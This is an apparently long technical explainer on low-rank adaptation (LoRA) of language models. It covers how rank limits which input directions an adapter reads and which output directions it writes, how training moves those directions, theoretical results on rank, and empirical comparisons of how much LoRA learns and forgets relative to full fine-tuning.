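# What LoRA's rank limit lets an adapter read and write: learning less, intruder dimensions, and new versus existing readers

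## How a weight matrix reads and writes, and what LoRA adds to it

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network, which means training it further on new data to improve it at a particular task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models too big to retrain and store separately for every task. The paper's largest test case was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A copy of GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, while a LoRA adapter for it could fit in 35 megabytes.

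LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. The addition has a limited rank, which caps how many separate patterns it can respond to in its input and how many separate changes it can make to its output. Within that cap, trained adapters might make the model sensitive to things it previously ignored, or they might connect abilities it already had. Hu and colleagues left the question open, calling the mechanism behind fine-tuning "far from clear".

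### Reading and writing in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In a mid-sized model, this vector has about 4,000 coordinates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers.

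Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns a weight to every earlier token, then copies over a transformed version of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both blocks take their input from the residual stream through a linear projection and add their result back to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier blocks have added. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

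A weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input x into an output Wx in two steps, called reading and writing. Reading takes the dot product of each row with x, which is large when x points along the row and zero when the two are at right angles. Writing uses each dot product to scale a direction in the output space, then adds up the scaled directions.

Different matrices write to different spaces. An MLP block's last matrix writes directly into the residual stream. A head's query and key matrices write into a small space used only by that head, where the dot product of a query and a key determines how much one token attends to another. So a change to a query matrix can redirect attention without writing to the stream directly.

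Elhage and colleagues also show how to check whether a layer reads what an earlier one wrote, by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix. They call the product "virtual weights". If the earlier layer writes along a direction at right angles to every row of the later input matrix, the product is zero for that direction and the later layer doesn't read it. The calculation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling before each block that can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for a varying factor. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that the channels between layers can be narrow, with models writing features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

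### A vector that nothing reads

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector that represents a concept, such as the ocean, to the residual stream halfway through the model. Even a large vector changes the model's behaviour only if some later component responds to it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study of Anthropic's Claude models, measured how much the response varies by direction. It fed unit-length directions into the next MLP block and compared the size of each output with the size for random directions. In the middle layers, the output was about ten times larger than random for directions that tend to make the model produce a particular word, now or later in the text. Directions that single MLP neurons write got hardly more response than random ones. The study treats this as a first approximation, since a block's response also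 depends on what else is in the stream.

It then switched off attention heads in one of its tests, which injects a concept into the activations and records how often the model reports the injection. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay word-like directions between tokens cut the rate of reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in those layers did not lower the rate. This is direct evidence that reports of an injected vector depend on a fairly small set of existing components.

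Fine-tuning could make a model respond to a previously ignored vector in at least two ways. It could produce a component that responds to the vector directly, or it could link the vector to another direction that existing components amplify.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where training can set every entry of ΔW freely. LoRA restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

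W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and r is far smaller than either dimension of W. α is a constant the user picks. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W frozen. The lettering varies between papers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), for example, swaps A and B.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 entries. At r = 16, LoRA trains only A and B, which have 16 × 4096 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

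Writing the product as a sum makes its action easier to see. If a₁ to a_r are the rows of A and b₁ to b_r the columns of B, then

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x)

Each row of A is a reading direction that takes one measurement of the input. The matching column of B is a writing direction, which the adapter adds to the output in proportion to that measurement. The rank of the update is the number of independent pairs, at most r. If an input is at right angles to every row of A, the adapter adds nothing to the output. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses this fact to analyse adapters for image generators. In the 4096-dimensional example, a rank-16 update adds nothing for inputs in a subspace of 4,080 dimensions.

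The cap applies to each matrix separately, though, and an adapter usually changes many matrices. The 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 had rank 4 on two matrices in each of 96 layers, for a total of 768 pairs.

Hu and colleagues initialized A with random Gaussian values and B with zeros, and *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes this as the usual initialization. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines instead drew A from a uniform distribution, with α = 32, following common software defaults. Either way, BA is zero at first, so the adapted model starts out equivalent to the base model.

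Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W′, meaning the change in loss per small change in each entry. The gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero on the first step. Only the writing directions change on that step, and they adjust to whatever the random rows of A read. Thinking Machines note that changes in A have negligible effect while B is small and matter more as B grows. The adapter's reading directions therefore start out arbitrary, and if their position is to matter, training has to move them somewhere useful.

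The factor α/r keeps the size of the update from depending much on the rank. Thinking Machines found that learning curves for different ranks were almost indistinguishable early in training. After training, a user can add (α/r)BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as it did without the adapter.

### The singular value decomposition

The individual rows of A are not a reliable guide to what an adapter reads. For any invertible r by r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A can change every row of A, but it leaves the product BA and the subspace that the rows span unchanged.

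The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, which is the same as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each vᵢ is a reading direction (a right singular vector), each uᵢ is a writing direction (a left singular vector), and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the link between them. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions, and the pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest.

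The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has two pairs. The stronger pair reads the second input coordinate and writes to the first output coordinate with strength 3. The weaker pair reads the first input coordinate and writes to the second output coordinate with strength 1. Given the input (2, 1), the stronger pair reads 1 and writes (3, 0), the weaker pair reads 2 and writes (0, 2), and the output is the sum of the two writes, (3, 2).

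A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has 4,096 such pairs, while a rank-16 update has at most 16 with nonzero strength. Researchers can decompose the update alone or the whole fine-tuned matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed the whole matrix and found strong singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which they named intruder dimensions. The LoRA models with these dimensions still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models.

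### New readers and rerouting

Every working adapter trivially adds readers, because its A matrix has nonzero rows. Adding readers is interesting only if training shaped the directions those rows read, if they differ from the directions the base model already read, and if the new behaviour needs them. Each of these conditions has to be checked.

In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large several times and compared the resulting A and B matrices. Runs on the same task produced similar B matrices, even from different random starts. In these runs, A depended more on its initial values than on the task, since runs with the same random start produced similar A matrices even when the tasks differed. They also report that leaving A random and untrained works nearly as well as training it.

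The difference between the adapter's directions and the base model's is partly one of degree, because a full-rank W responds at least slightly to every direction. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 update with the GPT-3 query matrix it modified, measuring size by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The update had size 6.91. The part of W that linked the same reading directions to the same writing directions had size 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for W's four strongest pairs. They concluded that the adapter amplified, by a factor of about 21.5, features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised, which was an early statement of the view that adapters reuse existing features.

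The measurement tests reading and writing together, so a low score has two possible explanations. W may have hardly responded to the adapter's reading directions, or it may have responded strongly but written the result in other directions. To test reading alone, one could compare the length of Wv when v is one of the adapter's reading directions with its length when v is a random direction.

Testing whether a direction in the update is necessary requires an intervention, such as removing it. *ReGRA* (2026), which proposes training adapters in two stages, decomposed rank-16 updates by SVD and deleted one component at a time. Most deletions had little effect and a few slightly improved performance, so a direction can be part of the update without being necessary. However, deleting components one at a time can understate their importance, since two components may have the same function and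 either may compensate for the loss of the other.

A **new reader** is a learned dependence on an input direction that the new behaviour needs and that the base model's component barely responded to. Evidence for one would be a direction that meets three conditions: the base matrix responds to it no more than to a random direction, training moved it away from its starting point, and removing it destroys the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if retraining B on random reading directions could not recover the behaviour.

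**Rerouting** means changing behaviour by linking information the model already represents to components that can already use it. If an adapter works this way, the relevant information should be detectable in the base model, and disabling those components should remove the gain. Success with random reading directions, or with a constant vector that doesn't depend on the input, would also suggest rerouting.

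An adapter can do some of each. For example, it might learn a reading direction new to the matrix, so that it picks up the ignored ocean vector, and write along a direction that later layers already amplified. Evidence about how later layers respond to the adapter's output is therefore not enough to determine whether its reading direction is new.

Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) give a clear example of rerouting downstream in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. In their task, a short program sets K to apple, B to K and D to B, and the model must follow these references to give the value of D. With two such chains of 24 lines each mixed together, the frozen Qwen3-8B got 15.5% right. Adding a rank-8 LoRA at a single layer raised that to 99%. The LoRA acts directly on the residual stream, as though it were adapting an identity matrix at that point, and has 65,537 trainable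 parameters, including one overall scale.

The adapter acts on each token separately, so frozen attention heads have to carry information from one line of the program to another. When Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line that defined its variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of six to twelve lines fell to chance. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 instead left accuracy at 98% or above. On sixteen-line chains, removing ten heads that attend to the defining line lowered accuracy from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 83%.

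The LoRA's placement mattered just as much. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest chain the model could reliably follow from 20.5 lines to 5.2. The adapter was the same size, but too few of the layers that could use its output came after it, as with the ocean vector. There is strong evidence that the adapter's output relies on mechanisms the model already had. Whether its input does too is still an open question, because what the eight rows of A respond to hasn't been identified.

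## Theory: what a rank-limited update can and cannot read or write

Algebra alone can narrow down what a trained adapter could respond to, but it can't identify what the adapter does respond to. A rank-r update depends on its input x only through the r measurements a₁·x to a_r·x, so two inputs with the same measurements get the same addition, even if they differ in other ways. The addition is always a combination of b₁ to b_r, so it stays within a space of at most r dimensions.

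### One pair in three dimensions

Suppose a 3 by 3 matrix W has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It copies the first coordinate of its input, doubles the second and ignores the third. We add a rank-1 adapter with reading direction a = (0, 0, 1) and writing direction b = (3, 0, 0), omitting the factor α/r for simplicity.

Given the input (1, 1, 2), W produces (1, 2, 0). The adapter reads 2 and adds (6, 0, 0), for a total of (7, 2, 0). Given (5, −4, 2), W produces (5, −8, 0), but the adapter again reads 2 and adds (6, 0, 0). Given (1, 1, 0), the adapter adds nothing.

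One pair was therefore enough to make the matrix respond to a direction it had ignored. Setting a = v does the same in 4,096 dimensions for any direction v that W ignores. Rank limits how many readers an adapter can add to a matrix, but it doesn't limit which directions those readers can respond to.

The limit begins to matter when the task needs a second, different response. Suppose the adapter should also respond to the second coordinate by writing to the third output. A single pair can't produce both responses. With a = (0, 1, 1), the adapter reads only the sum of the second and third coordinates and writes in the same direction for either, so its output for the input (0, 1, −1) is zero. More than r concepts can share r measurements in this way, provided the model can tolerate some confusion between them.

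The choice of b also matters. With b = (3, 0, 0), the adapted matrix gives the same output for (0, 0, 1) as for (3, 0, 0), so later layers treat one unit of the new input as three units of an old one. The adapter has added a new reader, but its output goes through existing processing. With b = (0, 0, 3), the adapter writes to a coordinate that W never wrote to, which is useless unless some later component reads that coordinate. A pair can also remove a reader, as when a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, −2, 0) cancel W's response to the second coordinate.

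### Where the adapter sits

An adapter's input depends on which matrix it modifies. Most current language models use a gated MLP, in which a gate matrix and an up matrix both read the residual stream. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output. A down matrix takes this product as input and writes its own output back to the stream.

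| Adapted matrix | What A reads | Where B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | The residual stream | A head's query–key space, which affects only the attention weights |
| Value | The residual stream | A head's value space, then the stream via the output matrix |
| Attention output | The combined results of the heads | The residual stream |
| Gate, up | The residual stream | The MLP's hidden neurons |
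| Down | The activations of those neurons | The residual stream |

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream, and a block's gate and up matrices both map v to zero. The hidden neurons then have the same activations with or without v, apart from a slight rescaling by layer normalisation. The down matrix receives only these activations, so no adapter on it can detect v, whatever the adapter's rank. The same is true of an adapter on the attention output matrix if the query, key and value matrices all map v to zero. Adapters in these two positions can only make new use of what earlier matrices pass on. To read a direction that those matrices map to zero, an adapter has to modify a query, key, value, gate or up matrix, or act on the stream directly.

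Adapters on query and key matrices face a different restriction, because they affect attention only when they change the differences between tokens' scores. Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. When an adapter adds b to a query, it changes the score of each available token by b·k, where k is that token's key. If two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 2), then b = (1, 0) raises both scores by 1 and leaves the attention weights unchanged, while b = (0, 1) raises only the second score, by 2, and shifts attention towards that token. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to tighten its bounds on the rank that fine-tuning needs. It also uses the fact that a change to a value matrix affects the output only after attention has averaged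 it over tokens and the frozen output matrix has transformed it.

The product BA is also linear, so doubling the input doubles the adapter's response, and reversing the input's sign reverses it. An adapter therefore needs one of the model's own nonlinear functions to respond only when a concept is strongly present. For example, some neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the frozen weights give such a neuron an input of −2 on ordinary text and an adapter adds a·x, the neuron outputs zero until a·x exceeds 2. An adapter on a down matrix, by contrast, reads the neurons' outputs after the nonlinearity, so its response can be a nonlinear function of the stream.

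### Directions the task never uses

Some of what the rows of A read may have no effect on the task. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the activations entering an adapted matrix during training. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues observe that, if everything upstream stays fixed, the training loss depends on an update T only through the product TH. Adding a vector orthogonal to every column of H to a row of A does not change the loss, so the training data can't determine that part of the row.

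*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) gives an example in which ranking directions by their strength in the weights is misleading. An update to a query matrix has two singular directions. Every input from the task is at right angles to the stronger one, so that direction never changes an attention score, while the weaker one is active on nearly every input. Keeping just the top component of the raw SVD would therefore discard the only direction that affects the task's attention scores.

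His remedy is to weight the update by the queries and keys that occur in the task before decomposing it. If T_r is the sum of the squared singular values after the first r, then some rank-r update reproduces the target's attention weights with an average error of at most T_r/4 or √(2T_r), whichever is smaller. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the weighted singular values were 3, 1 and 0.2, the bound would be 0.26 at rank 1 and 0.01 at rank 2.

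This upper bound assumes that a dense query update produced the target and that queries and keys vary independently, though Conangla Planes also gives a version without the independence assumption. The matching lower bound can be very loose, and with illustrative values for its constants it is about 20,000 times smaller than the upper bound. Both bounds cover only the error in one head's attention weights, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

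### How small updates add up across layers

The combined effect of an adapter's updates can have a much higher rank than any single one of them. If two linear layers W₁ and W₂ receive updates T₁ and T₂, the change in their product is

(W₂ + T₂)(W₁ + T₁) − W₂W₁ = T₂(W₁ + T₁) + W₂T₁

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so the whole change can have rank 2r. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that in a chain of L linear layers, rank-r updates can produce any change of rank up to rL in the overall product, provided that the weight matrices and certain related matrices are invertible. Matrices with random continuous entries meet this condition with probability one. For 32 layers of width 4,096, rank 128 in each layer would be enough to turn the product into almost any 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

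This result extends to fully connected networks with a nonlinear function between layers. LoRA can turn such a network into any smaller target network if its rank is at least the frozen network's width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth. The proof assigns several frozen layers to each target layer and adjusts the biases (constants added at each layer) so that most of the nonlinear functions act linearly over a bounded range of inputs. Each group of layers then behaves like a linear chain followed by one nonlinear step. This requires training the biases as well as A and B, and ordinary LoRA doesn't train the biases.

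Zeng and Lee show that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size, or 2,048 in a model with 4,096 coordinates, can make a transformer match any target transformer of the same architecture. Their transformers lack skip connections, which carry each block's input past the block and so create the residual stream. The theorem therefore applies to a rather different architecture from the one in which adapters read from and write to a shared stream.

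These ranks are far higher than the 8 or 16 that people often use. The proofs have to cover arbitrary targets, including ones unrelated to what the frozen model learned. A typical fine-tuning task presumably needs a much smaller change, but the theorems don't establish this.

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues try to derive a low rank from the training objective instead. With a penalty equivalent to ordinary weight decay on A and B, they prove that a single adapted matrix has an optimal update whose rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m × rank(H), where m is the number of outputs and H is the matrix of training activations. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix whose training activations span the whole input space, the bound allows ranks up to 5,792. It doesn't restrict the rank in that case, because a matrix of that size can't have a rank above 4,096. Their bounds for attention heads are tighter, but they fall below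 the head's width only if the data contain few tokens or the activations occupy few dimensions. The bounds therefore explain why low-rank solutions exist on small or repetitive datasets better than they explain why rank 8 often works on large ones.

### How training moves the reading directions

Whether an adapter could read a direction is one matter, and whether gradient descent would teach it to is another. Write s for the scale α/r. For each token, let x be the input to the adapted matrix and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for the full matrix is then G = Σδxᵀ, summed over tokens. Applying the chain rule to the product BA, as Zhu and colleagues do for a general layer, gives the gradients for the k-th pair:

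- for the writing direction bₖ: sΣ(aₖ·x)δ
- for the reading direction aₖ: sΣ(bₖ·δ)x

How each factor changes depends on the other factor. The writing direction bₖ changes by a weighted sum of output gradients, with more weight on tokens that aₖ reads strongly. The reading direction aₖ changes by a weighted sum of inputs, with more weight on tokens where writing along bₖ would affect the loss more.

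Since B starts at zero, the first step leaves A where it was. With learning rate η, that step sets B to −ηsG₀A₀ᵀ, so the adapter changes the weight matrix by

sBA₀ = −ηs²G₀A₀ᵀA₀

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weight matrix by −ηG₀. LoRA's first step is that same update multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, which keeps only the part that lies in the span of A₀'s random rows. Sixteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average 1/256 of the squared length of any given vector. A direction that matters to the task is therefore weakened but seldom reduced to exactly zero, so training can amplify it.

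The second step moves A to A₀ + η²s²A₀G₀ᵀG₁, where G₁ is the gradient after the first step. If G₁ is close to G₀, this stretches the rows of A towards the input directions in which the gradient is strongest. The change in A is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the readers change more slowly than the writers early on.

With plain gradient descent, every change to a row of A is a weighted sum of training inputs. If v is at right angles to all of those inputs, aₖ·v keeps its random initial value throughout training, so the adapter can't learn a reader for v. In the three-dimensional example, if every training input had zero as its third coordinate and a started at (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), the third entry of a would stay at 0.3 however long training lasted.

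The adapter may still respond to such a direction by accident. Training has by now made the writing direction large, and the leftover 0.3 multiplies it, so v produces some output that nothing in the data shaped. Weight decay would gradually shrink the leftover.

A direction v is probably rarely completely absent from a large dataset, because activations from enough varied text will have some component in nearly every direction. But if the training inputs have only a tiny component along v, the gradient for reading v is tiny too. The choice of training vectors is therefore very important for an adapter meant to detect vectors that an experimenter inserts.

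The argument also needs a qualification for Adam, the optimiser that most people use, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Take a gradient of (3, 1, 0), which is at right angles to (1, −3, 0). If the optimiser keeps only the signs, the step becomes (1, 1, 0), whose dot product with (1, −3, 0) is −2. A can therefore move along directions that no training input contained. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) assumes that Adam's steps for A stay roughly aligned with the signs of the input, so the input still influences them even if they leave the span of the inputs. Movement along an absent direction doesn't affect the training loss, so a row of A moving towards some vector is weak evidence, on its own, that the adapter learned to read it.

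How much of the learning happens in A may depend on the initialization. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, split each change in the adapter's output into a part due to B, a part due to A and a part due to both changing at once. They analysed the limit of large width and rank, using sign-based steps as a stand-in for Adam. If A starts random and B starts at zero, the part due to B stays constant as rank grows, while the two parts involving A shrink in proportion to 1/√r, so the adapter behaves increasingly like one with a frozen random A.

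Starting with B random and A zero reverses the roles. The part due to A then stays constant, and the part due to B alone is smaller by a factor of r divided by the width. If this carries over to real training, whether an adapter trains its readers could depend on which matrix started at zero, even at equal rank. Chen and colleagues consider a fixed number of steps and a single adapted layer, so A might still catch up in a long training run.

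### Alignment with the first full gradient

*One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) studied where A and B end up in a simple case, where the model is linear, the labels contain no noise, and the ideal weight change has a low rank r*. Because the inputs are spread over every direction, the first full fine-tuning gradient also has rank r*, and its SVD gives r* reading directions and r* writing directions.

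They prove that B enters the space of those writing directions on the first step, as the formula above shows, and never leaves it. A takes longer. If its random starting values are small enough and r is at least 2r*, its main reading directions come to match the gradient's after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input dimension. So in this setting LoRA trains readers, and which ones can be predicted from a single full gradient at the start.

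However, the condition on the starting values is strict. Even in the most favourable case, where the gradient's r* singular values are all equal, the starting values must scale as d^(−5/4), whereas a common initialization scales as d^(−1/2). At d = 4,096, they must be about 500 times smaller than in that initialization, before counting other factors such as the size of the gradient. A's alignment is therefore less secure than B's in ordinary training.

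Starting A and B at the gradient's strongest singular directions could avoid the search. Zhang and colleagues did this for Llama 2-7B, also rescaling the gradients, and at rank 8 they beat ordinary LoRA by 6.91 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) instead briefly fine-tunes the full model, averages the gradients from 64 batches along the way, restores the original weights and starts the adapter from the SVD of the average. On Llama 3.1-8B this reached 73.94% on GSM8K, compared with 67.78% for ordinary LoRA and 73.69% for full fine-tuning.

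The method also gives more rank to some layers than to others, which could account for part of the gain. Without that step, it still reached 72.40%. Without the SVD initialization, it fell to 68.92%. Computing the gradients from 64 batches at the original weights, with no trial run, gave 72.13%. Much of ordinary LoRA's shortfall in this comparison therefore came from where its pairs started. Better solutions of similar size existed, but training from a random A didn't find them in one pass over the data.

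### A model in which the new direction is missing from pretraining

*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical case of an adapter that learns something the pretrained weights lack. The model is one attention head whose queries and keys share the same weights, and its scores come from the matrix WWᵀ + wwᵀ, up to scaling. Pretraining learns the high-rank matrix W from a number of sequences proportional to D², where D is the dimension of the token vectors. Fine-tuning then freezes W and learns the vector w from a number of sequences proportional to D.

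The true rule for the pretraining task has the same form as WWᵀ. The fine-tuning task adds w\*w\*ᵀ, where w\* is a random vector that did not affect the pretraining labels. Because W has full rank, it responds somewhat to every direction, including w\*, but there is no reason to expect a stronger response to w\* than to other random directions. Training the rank-one update has to find w\* from the fine-tuning data.

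The learned update consistently lowered the test error below the frozen model's, and simulations closely matched the predicted errors. Since the update can supply only one direction, the gain came from information about w\* that W didn't contain, which fits the definition of a new reader.

Pretraining still helps, but indirectly. In a linear version of the model, it affects fine-tuning only through a noise term, Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q. Here Δ is the noise in the labels, Q₀ and Q measure the size of the true and learned pretraining weights, and M measures how well they align. If pretraining is perfect, Q₀, M and Q are equal and only Δ/2 remains. The better the frozen weights explain the part of the task shared with pretraining, the lower this noise is and the fewer examples the adapter needs to find the new direction. With softmax attention, the same term captures most of pretraining's effect.

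They also found that test error can be a poor guide to whether the adapter learned the right direction. When fine-tuning reused sequences from pretraining, a model that had memorised them recovered w\* best, because memorisation removed most of the noise, but its test error was worse than a more regularised model's.

The result shows that a rank-one update can learn a new reader, but not that adapters for language models usually do, because the setup builds a missing direction into the task. The inputs are also random Gaussian vectors, and the analysis describes the weights that minimise the regularised training loss, not how training reaches them.

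### Solutions that training may not reach

The expressive-power theorems don't establish whether training will find a solution that the adapter's rank allows. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee analyse no particular fine-tuning algorithm, and *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adds that capacity is a separate question from how many examples training needs. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues don't rule out local minima where training could get stuck. Poor results from a small adapter therefore don't show on their own whether its rank was too low or training failed to find a solution that the rank allows.

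Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, study a case where rank can't be the problem. The target depends on the input only through its dot product with one unit vector, ω\*. The pretrained model already reads that direction, but with strength μ instead of 1. A rank-one correction uω, with strength u and direction ω, fixes this exactly when ω = ω\* and u = 1 − μ. This correction amplifies an existing reader, the kind of change Hu and colleagues believed they saw in GPT-3.

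Training starts with u near zero and ω nearly at right angles to ω\*. As with A and B in general, u grows only if ω is somewhat aligned with ω\*, and ω turns only if u isn't zero. In the linear case, the early growth rate is proportional to √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1, so raising μ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about 21 times smaller. A model that starts closer to the answer has a smaller error, which gives the adapter a weaker signal for finding the direction.

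Nwemadji and colleagues prove that for some combinations of pretraining strength and nonlinear function, training never leaves this early phase, even though a rank-one update can represent the exact solution. Transforming the labels, for instance by squaring them, can allow training to leave it. They also used LoRA to fine-tune image models from successive pretraining checkpoints, from handwritten characters to pictures of clothing and from photographs of objects to house numbers. Later checkpoints were sometimes more accurate on the original task but did worse on the new one after fine-tuning.

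## Training comparisons: how much LoRA learns and forgets

The theory does not establish how far ordinary adapters fall short of full fine-tuning in practice. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in programming and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Biderman and colleagues trained the model in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or web pages about mathematics. Instruction tuning used questions with worked answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths, for up to 16 passes (epochs). They applied adapters to every attention and MLP matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They searched for the best learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, since LoRA's was about ten times higher.

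"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. It measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, where a lower average means more forgetting.

| Training | Target score, LoRA | Target score, full | General score, LoRA | General score, full |
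|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Maths pretraining | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Code instruction tuning | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Maths instruction tuning | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256 unless marked otherwise. The target scores are each method's best, while the general scores mostly come from late in training, so a row sometimes combines scores from different checkpoints.

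In continued pretraining, LoRA scored below full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap widened with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter scored about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. The final gap in code is only about 6 of 164 problems, which is weak evidence on its own, but the gap in maths is about 119 of 1,319.

In instruction tuning, a high enough rank closed most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At epoch 4 of the code training, ranks 16, 64 and 256 scored 0.358, 0.417 and 0.498. Maths needed a lower rank, with rank 64 already scoring 0.624. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because maths problems written in English are closer than code to the pretraining data. On a general mixture of instructions and conversations, even the lower ranks they tested matched full fine-tuning.

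### Forgetting at different ranks

An adapter that changes the model less will usually learn less and forget less, so it is more useful to compare how much each method forgets for a given amount of learning. Biderman and colleagues plotted the general score against the target score for every checkpoint. In code pretraining, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA at every HumanEval score both reached. In code instruction tuning, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less.

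The maths curves looked different. In pretraining, the curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning roughly overlapped until 4 billion tokens, when full fine-tuning scored much higher on GSM8K without forgetting more. In maths instruction tuning, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off throughout.

The difference probably comes from the data. Of the four datasets, the maths web pages caused the least forgetting, and a language detector classed 99.7% of them as English. Training on them is partly practice on ordinary prose, which would protect general abilities even when nothing restricts the update. Code provides less of this practice, so LoRA's restriction can prevent more forgetting. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require varying how closely the data resembles ordinary prose while keeping the task the same.

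Within LoRA, higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) argues that rank controls forgetting only for some tasks. Steele studied training on one task after another and related the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks to the angle between the tasks' gradients. In synthetic tasks with chosen angles, forgetting averaged 0.806 across ranks 1 to 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.007.

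The tests on real models covered only ranks 4, 8 and 16, and the standard deviation was 10% to 19% of the mean. In a sequence of image tasks, forgetting varied with rank: it was 8.6 points at rank 4, 13.5 at rank 8 and 12.7 at rank 16. To reconcile these findings with those of Biderman and colleagues, Steele proposes that extra rank increases forgetting when the tasks' gradients overlap, as they often do in instruction tuning, but not when the gradients are nearly at right angles.

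The choice of α could also explain some of the similarity between ranks. Steele kept α at 16, so the usual scaling factor α/r fell from 4 to 1 as rank rose, while Biderman and colleagues set α to 2r, which kept it at 2. Thinking Machines found that with α fixed, different ranks learn at nearly the same pace early in training. Short runs would therefore show similar forgetting at different ranks, whatever the angle between the tasks. This makes Steele's results weak evidence that a language model forgets as much at rank 1 as at rank 32.

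There is better evidence that forgetting can vary a lot at a single rank. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, introduced LaLoRA, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is an adapter weight, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ uses squared gradients to measure how sensitive the loss on a small sample of general text is to that weight. The penalty for changing a weight is therefore larger when the weight matters more to general text.

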